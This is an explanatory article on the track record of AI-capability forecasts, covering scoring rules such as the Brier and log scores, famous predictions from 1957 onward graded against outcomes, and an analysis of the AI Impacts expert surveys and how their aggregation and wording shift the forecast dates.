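# Forecasts of AI progress: their track record, why they miss, and what prediction markets and better measurement can add

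## How AI forecasts are made and scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. People have made such estimates for about seventy years, at first in lectures and interviews, later in surveys, contests and markets. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to give the field a track record, and much of it is poor. Early predictions of when machines would match humans were mostly too early, while most of the scored forecasts made since 2021 predicted slower progress than occurred.

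Governments, investors and AI companies act on these forecasts anyway. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that officials need some view of the pace of AI progress to set national policy, investors to allocate capital, and laboratory leaders to plan research. They advise governments to agree on triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to complete multiweek software projects on their own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also committed in its 2023 safety framework to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks from its models, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

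Any new forecast starts from a high level of AI capability. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. A year later, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often finish tasks that would take that person a day or more, and have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025.

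### What makes a prediction checkable

A forecast is a stated probability, date or number for something that people can later check. It needs an event, a date and a rule for resolution, which means settling the question once the outcome is known. "AI will soon transform work" is not a forecast. It can never turn out wrong, because it has no date, "transform" could mean almost anything, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it came true.

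Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has a question titled *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The site will take the top score from a named web page of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December, and will stop accepting forecasts the day before. The question gives a starting value of 38.3%, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro held on 2 February 2026. In a companion question, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), ties go to the model that reached the score first.

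Writing a good forecasting question depends largely on such details. Metaculus, another large forecasting site, tells authors in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and provide for the case where that source stops publishing. It also recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because people have no agreed way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Question writers usually fix this by replacing the broad question with several narrow ones.

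Small differences in wording can greatly change the answer to a forecasting question. "Will Waymo expand to London?", an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which arrive months apart. For "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI of human-level breadth, the gap can be decades. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because the first means a system in a laboratory and the second means a change in the economy.

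However, a concrete rule usually covers less than the idea behind it, which makes it easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes AGI dates on forecasting platforms earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions. A question can also resolve cleanly but provide little information about what you wanted to know. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of machine-learning research problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that these problems are tidy and give quick feedback, so a high score does not show that AI can automate real AI research.

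### The kinds of forecast

Many short-range questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. OSWorld, for example, has 361 computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's time horizon instead measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a success rate of 50% or 80%, where length is the working time a skilled human needs.

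Methods for forecasting AI progress include surveys, panels and tournaments. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many people, often AI scientists, and report the spread of answers. A panel questions the same members repeatedly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, draws on a panel that collects views every month from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions and the organisers score them on accuracy. Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so.

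In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. In trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a curve to past data, such as the computing power used in training, and extends it. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events, which planners may find useful even if they think it unlikely. People can also forecast the result of an experiment before researchers run it.

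According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group combines the answers to its annual AI survey into one number by taking each person's middle estimate and then the median of those estimates, so a few extreme answers barely change the result.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, was the forecaster wrong? Weather forecasters argued over this sort of thing for half a century. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered the answer that most people still use. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², averaged over all the questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier added up the squared gaps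 for "rain" and "no rain", so scores on the original scale run from 0 to 2.)

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, and one event:

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen |
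|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Ben says 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

Both scores give forecasters the best expected result when they report what they believe. Suppose Ana believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't change the last term, so she does best by reporting *q*, which makes the first term zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if an honest report gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. If the Brier score used the absolute difference between *p* and *y* instead of its square, someone who believed 60% would do best to report 100%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, also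 gives forecasters no reason to report their exact beliefs, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a third forecaster says 1% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98, not much worse than Ana's 0.81, but the log score is −4.61, twice as bad as hers. A forecast of 0% would score 1 on the Brier scale and minus infinity on the logarithmic scale.

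### Why one question proves little

In the table, Ben beats Ana if the event happens and loses to her if it does not. Neither result is strong evidence of who is the better forecaster. If the true chance was 10%, exactly as Ana forecast, her expected Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.18, yet one time in ten the event happens and Ben scores much better. Over ten separate questions of the same kind, Ben still leads about 7% of the time, and over twenty, about 1%.

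That arithmetic assumes the questions are unrelated, but AI questions rarely are. One strong new model can raise the top score on many benchmarks in the same month, and Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in its 2025 analysis were closely correlated. Five misses in one year may therefore count for little more than one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that linked questions can also reward gambling. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a forecaster could have treated one winner as certain and answered every question about 2025 policy on that basis. If the guess was right, this forecaster would beat a more careful one who allowed for both results. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers that gave the best chance of winning, even though this made individual answers less accurate.

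Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Calibration is only meaningful over many questions, so analysts group forecasts by stated probability and count how many of the events in each group occurred.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the next pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is more useful. Its average Brier score is better (0.0085 instead of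 0.0099), and so is its average log score (−0.032 instead of −0.056). Brier saw the same thing in rain forecasts, where the most useful probabilities were generally those near 0 or 1, provided that the forecaster had the skill to justify them.

Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared either. If events of a certain type happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that and always says 5% will average a Brier score of 0.0475. On coin-flip questions, a forecaster who knows only the odds and always says 50% will average 0.25. A score of 0.10 would be very poor on the 5% questions and excellent on the coin flips, so a ranking is meaningful only if everyone answered the same questions.

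### Two baselines

Even when forecasters answer the same questions, a good score may only show that the questions were easy. The remedy is to compare it with the score a forecaster with no special insight would have received. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasts' error was about 55% lower than that.

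AI has no long-run average of this sort, since most of its milestones happen once. Two other baselines do the job.

A "no change" forecast assumes that the next value will equal the last one. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across multiple businesses did no better than this. For AI benchmarks, "no change" is usually easy to beat. The top score on OSWorld was 24.5% when a survey of AI forecasters opened around the end of 2024, and 72.6% at the end of 2025. "No change" did better on public opinion. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share only rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6% over the same period, so "no change" was much closer.

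"The current trend continues" is the harder test for anything that has been rising steadily, but applying it takes some care. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% when the benchmark came out in early 2025, and the record was 38.3% a year later. A straight line through those two points reaches about 64% on 18 December 2026. But a straight line will eventually pass 100%, which no score can do, so analysts often work in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with *p* now standing for the score. On that scale, progress from 2% to 4% is about as large as progress from 10% to 20%, and a straight line through the same two points reaches about 77% by the same date. A forecast of 70% would be above the first trend and below the second, so analysts have to choose the scale before they know the result.

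## Public predictions by researchers and company leaders since 1957

The best-known predictions about AI come from speeches, books and interviews. Few included a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score, but many included a date that has now passed.

### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell that made four predictions, reprinted in Conversable Economist (2020). Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

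The chess forecast took forty years to come true: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. The other forecasts are harder to date because so much depends on the meaning of words like "important". For example, in the early 1960s the scientist W. R. Ashby praised a geometry program for a new proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reports that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that the proof went back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

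Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but his ten-year forecast was wrong because the progress took forty years.

Simon's other famous forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also found that the surrounding passage is more modest. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like human-level AI. This context supports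 Simon's view of the job market more than his view of the technology, because comparative advantage can leave people with work even if machines can do all of it. In 1980, twenty years after the date Muehlhauser gives, machines could do very little of it.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

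One of the most extreme predictions may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many reasons to distrust the journalist, who misspelled the name of the robot in the article's title and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky himself wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

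### The sceptics

Some critics of these optimists made the opposite mistake. Dreyfus wrote in his 1965 paper that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. A newsletter then printed the moves alongside his sentence. Papert, who had arranged the game, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus objected that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

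It was shaky even as a statement of fact, since a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Dreyfus's 1967 game against Mac Hack is weak evidence of how well the program played, because a chess coach who annotated it considers him a beginner (*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, 2017). Later writers also exaggerated what Dreyfus said. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but his paper reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one program in 1960.

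Dreyfus did predict that significant progress on problems like chess and Go "must await computers of an entirely different sort". A computer could solve such problems in principle by working through every possibility, he argued, but in practice there are far too many. People cope by sensing which parts of the board matter and leaving the rest vague, which he thought digital computers could not do. Digital computers now play both games better than any human.

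Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus more favorably. He thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods. On this reading, Dreyfus predicted that the methods would stall, and for most problems they did. Chess is still an awkward case, because Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, a method that programs already used on a small scale in the 1960s.

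Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better than either side. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He also warned that most predictions are too conservative, because people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

### A database of predictions

Individual stories like these are easy to pick to suit a conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be more systematic in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

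Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. Some phrases required judgement, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

The resulting dates often differed by fifty years or more. However, 34% of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the others (13 of 33). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else. They also found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

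Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. They had read one column as showing whether a person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

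The same post, which also appeared as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, includes a new breakdown by Armstrong:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

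The groups differed, although each contains few people. People working on AGI expected it soonest. They might have known more, or they might have chosen the field because they already expected AGI soon. There is still some clustering, since 36% of all the predictions fall 10 to 25 years ahead.

Muehlhauser objects instead that the predictions came from too few groups of people. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992.

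That gap matters because people often say that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed every time. In Muehlhauser's reading, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against overselling. If he is right, the early failures are closer to one episode of over-optimism in a small community than to a long series of independent mistakes, and they tell us less about today's forecasts.

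Even a perfect database would have another bias, because until everyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived, only dated predictions that were too early can be marked wrong. A 1965 prediction that it would arrive in 2065 may be decades too late, but no one can know that until human-level AI exists.

### Claims that have come due

Predictions about particular jobs and tasks are easier to check. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The New Republic quotes him as then adding, "It might be 10 years".

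Radiologists are still in demand. Their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that uses AI models to help check its verdicts. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

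These figures are about jobs, but Hinton's forecast was about performance. Gans, an economist who was at the event, separates the prediction from the advice to stop training people. The advice was bad. The prediction is harder to grade because Hinton did not say what "do better" covered. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he later said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said the original claim was that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years. That version is false. The narrower version may hold for certain kinds of image, but Knowable Magazine describes the main question now as how to combine AI with radiologists,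 partly because AI makes some mistakes that people would not.

Driverless cars have a longer list of missed dates. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, a prediction specific enough to leave little room for dispute over wording. Tesla only began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car.

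It depends on wording much more for three claims that came due in 2025:

- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a blog post. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. After the deadline, the claim shrank to code "at Anthropic", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The original did not specify whose code it meant, or whether a line counts as AI-written if a person directed and corrected the work.
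- **Sam Altman**, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as missed too, and Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, takes the same view. Strictly, though, a statement that something "may" happen cannot fail. Programmers were already using AI agents in 2025, so a generous judge could say the first ones had joined.
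- **Elon Musk**, when someone asked him in May 2024 how long AGI would take, answered "Next year." He has since moved the date to the end of 2026. "AGI" has many definitions, but the Ledger graded him on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI did not meet that standard.

### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that AI had progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. Company leaders were the main exception, but in his view they were only a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

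The rule works fairly well for Amodei's prediction. Eighteen months from his statement is September 2026, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, though he had predicted something broader. The rule also works for part of Altman's claim. Agents now do a good deal of software work, but Todd sees no large effects yet on GDP or employment.

Musk is the hardest case for Todd. According to Intelligibberish, Musk has predicted for several years running that AGI would arrive within a year. A forecaster who postpones the date by a year every year will seem to be off by only a year at each check, however long AGI actually takes.

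Whether a forecast missed by "a little" also depends on how you measure the error. An event that arrives in 18 months instead of six is a year late, but it took three times as long as predicted. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was out by a factor of four, which is not much worse in proportion. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives a harsher assessment than Todd's, finding that executives' predictions are typically two to three years too early. One reason it gives is that getting a technology to work reliably in production takes much longer than demonstrations suggest. This fits the cases above. The worst misses, on radiologists and robotaxis, were about AI taking over work in hospitals or the physical world, while the coding claim was about what AI could do inside software companies.

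The optimists were right about mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the recent advances. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution that month to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems with a million-dollar reward. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems that Todd calls important. AI had therefore proved the kind of theorem Simon and Newell predicted, 59 years after their deadline.

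### Which predictions people remember

All these statements are well known because they were bold or came from famous people, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believed. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss when human-level AI might arrive, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. Poll responses were much more cautious than the famous quotations. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of respondents said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

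Counting hits and misses is therefore not very informative. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five claims by September 2026 and counted one as a hit, but it sets out to collect "the loudest public predictions", and a different five could give a very different rate. Vague wording and missing probabilities make such counts even less informative. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found the same problems in long-range forecasts on many subjects, and these forecasts usually had no baseline for comparison.

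The Ledger's one hit shows why the probability given in a forecast matters. The Ledger credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's system did, with 35 points out of 42. But the prediction came from a bet with another researcher, Paul Christiano, and both thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky only put the chance above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. Forecasts of exactly 16% and 8% would have earned Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

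## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also reach the many AI researchers who have never made a public prediction. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace.

AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Another is when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls "full automation of labour". For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider when this becomes possible, not when companies adopt it.

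*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the 2022 and 2023 figures below. Each date is the point at which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
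| 2016 | 352 | Two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Six leading conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One of its forecasts, on mathematics, has already missed by more than any other in the series.

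The date researchers forecast for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed through 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang and colleagues, reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which they believe no one had done before for forecasts of AI progress.

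### Who answers

Forecast dates depend on which researchers are surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. Every forecast in the survey varied with the conference the respondent attended. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain, much like the AGI researchers in Armstrong's breakdown of public predictions.

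In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% of those asked said "not much".

Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had been less likely to open it. The commenter credited AI Impacts with trying to reduce this problem, which a larger sample would not fix. Such a bias would most directly affect answers about danger, but it could also affect the forecast dates if the people who reply are also the ones who expect AI to progress quickly.

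### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to the three points. This gives a probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that, according to person *i*, the milestone will be feasible by year *t*. The analysts then take the average of all *N* curves at each year:

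*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

The headline date is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose five people put the chance of some milestone by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 97%. The mean is 39%, which is far from all five answers, and the median is 5%. Answers to the real survey are often split this way. When asked for the chance of full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gave answers near 0% and another gave answers near 100%.

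*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey results using the median instead of the mean. Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he considers them two versions of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
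| Full automation (all occupations), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116.) The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 even though no respondent has changed an answer. The date of 2843 results from the averaging, because some respondents' curves stay near zero for centuries and keep the mean below 80% long after most of the others have reached 100%.

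Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median because, unlike the mean, it gives the same result whether you combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. A mean of years would also be useless here. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

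The choice of curve mattered much less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

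He recommends against quoting a single year. In his summary, the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This summary still omits how much they disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

### How wording changes the answer

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is the clearest sign that these dates are unreliable. In 2023 the 50% date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for machines doing all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. It is hard to see which occupations would be left once machines could do this. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from different kinds of people answering them.

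Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name one that they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may bring obstacles to mind. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

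None of these explains the gap well enough to show which date to believe. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved a year earlier, while the date for full automation moved nearly three decades later.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts gives half of the respondents a probability and asks for a year ("when will there be a 50% chance?"). It gives the other half a year and asks for a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but asking for a year reliably produces earlier dates. In 2023, answers to the year question implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers to the probability question implied 34 years. The published date gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

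This effect also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. One group gave a median of 20 years for when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, while the other gave a median of 30% for the chance of HLMI within 20 years.

Most readers never learn that the 2023 survey gave a later date for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because articles rarely quote the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

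Four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. This agreement doesn't show that 5% is correct, but it suggests that respondents had a more settled view of that risk than of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Thirteen years earlier in a single year

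Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Grace and colleagues found that adding four more venues had no notable effect on opinion, so the larger sample does not appear to explain the change. Question wording can't explain it either, because even the version that produces later dates gave a figure of 34 years until HLMI in 2023, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

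The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys. Changing a forecast after surprising news is reasonable, so the revision does not by itself show poor judgement in 2023. But if a year of progress can shorten the expected wait by about a third, the forecast of 2060 was never firm, even though it had looked steady since 2016.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed oddly little. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, and their 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI. Still, researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would do next.

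### Milestones compared with outcomes

Forecasts about single tasks are easier to check than HLMI. In these surveys a task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This is a low bar, because nobody has to build the product. Six milestones can reasonably be judged by December 2026:

| Task | Survey | 50% date | Outcome | Result |
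|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | AI translated the major languages well by about then | On time |
| Write high-school essays | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 | Early |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | AI agents can do software projects of this kind | Early |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | AI agents can do this | Early |
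| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | AI did this in 2026 | Early |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | AI did this in 2026 | Early |

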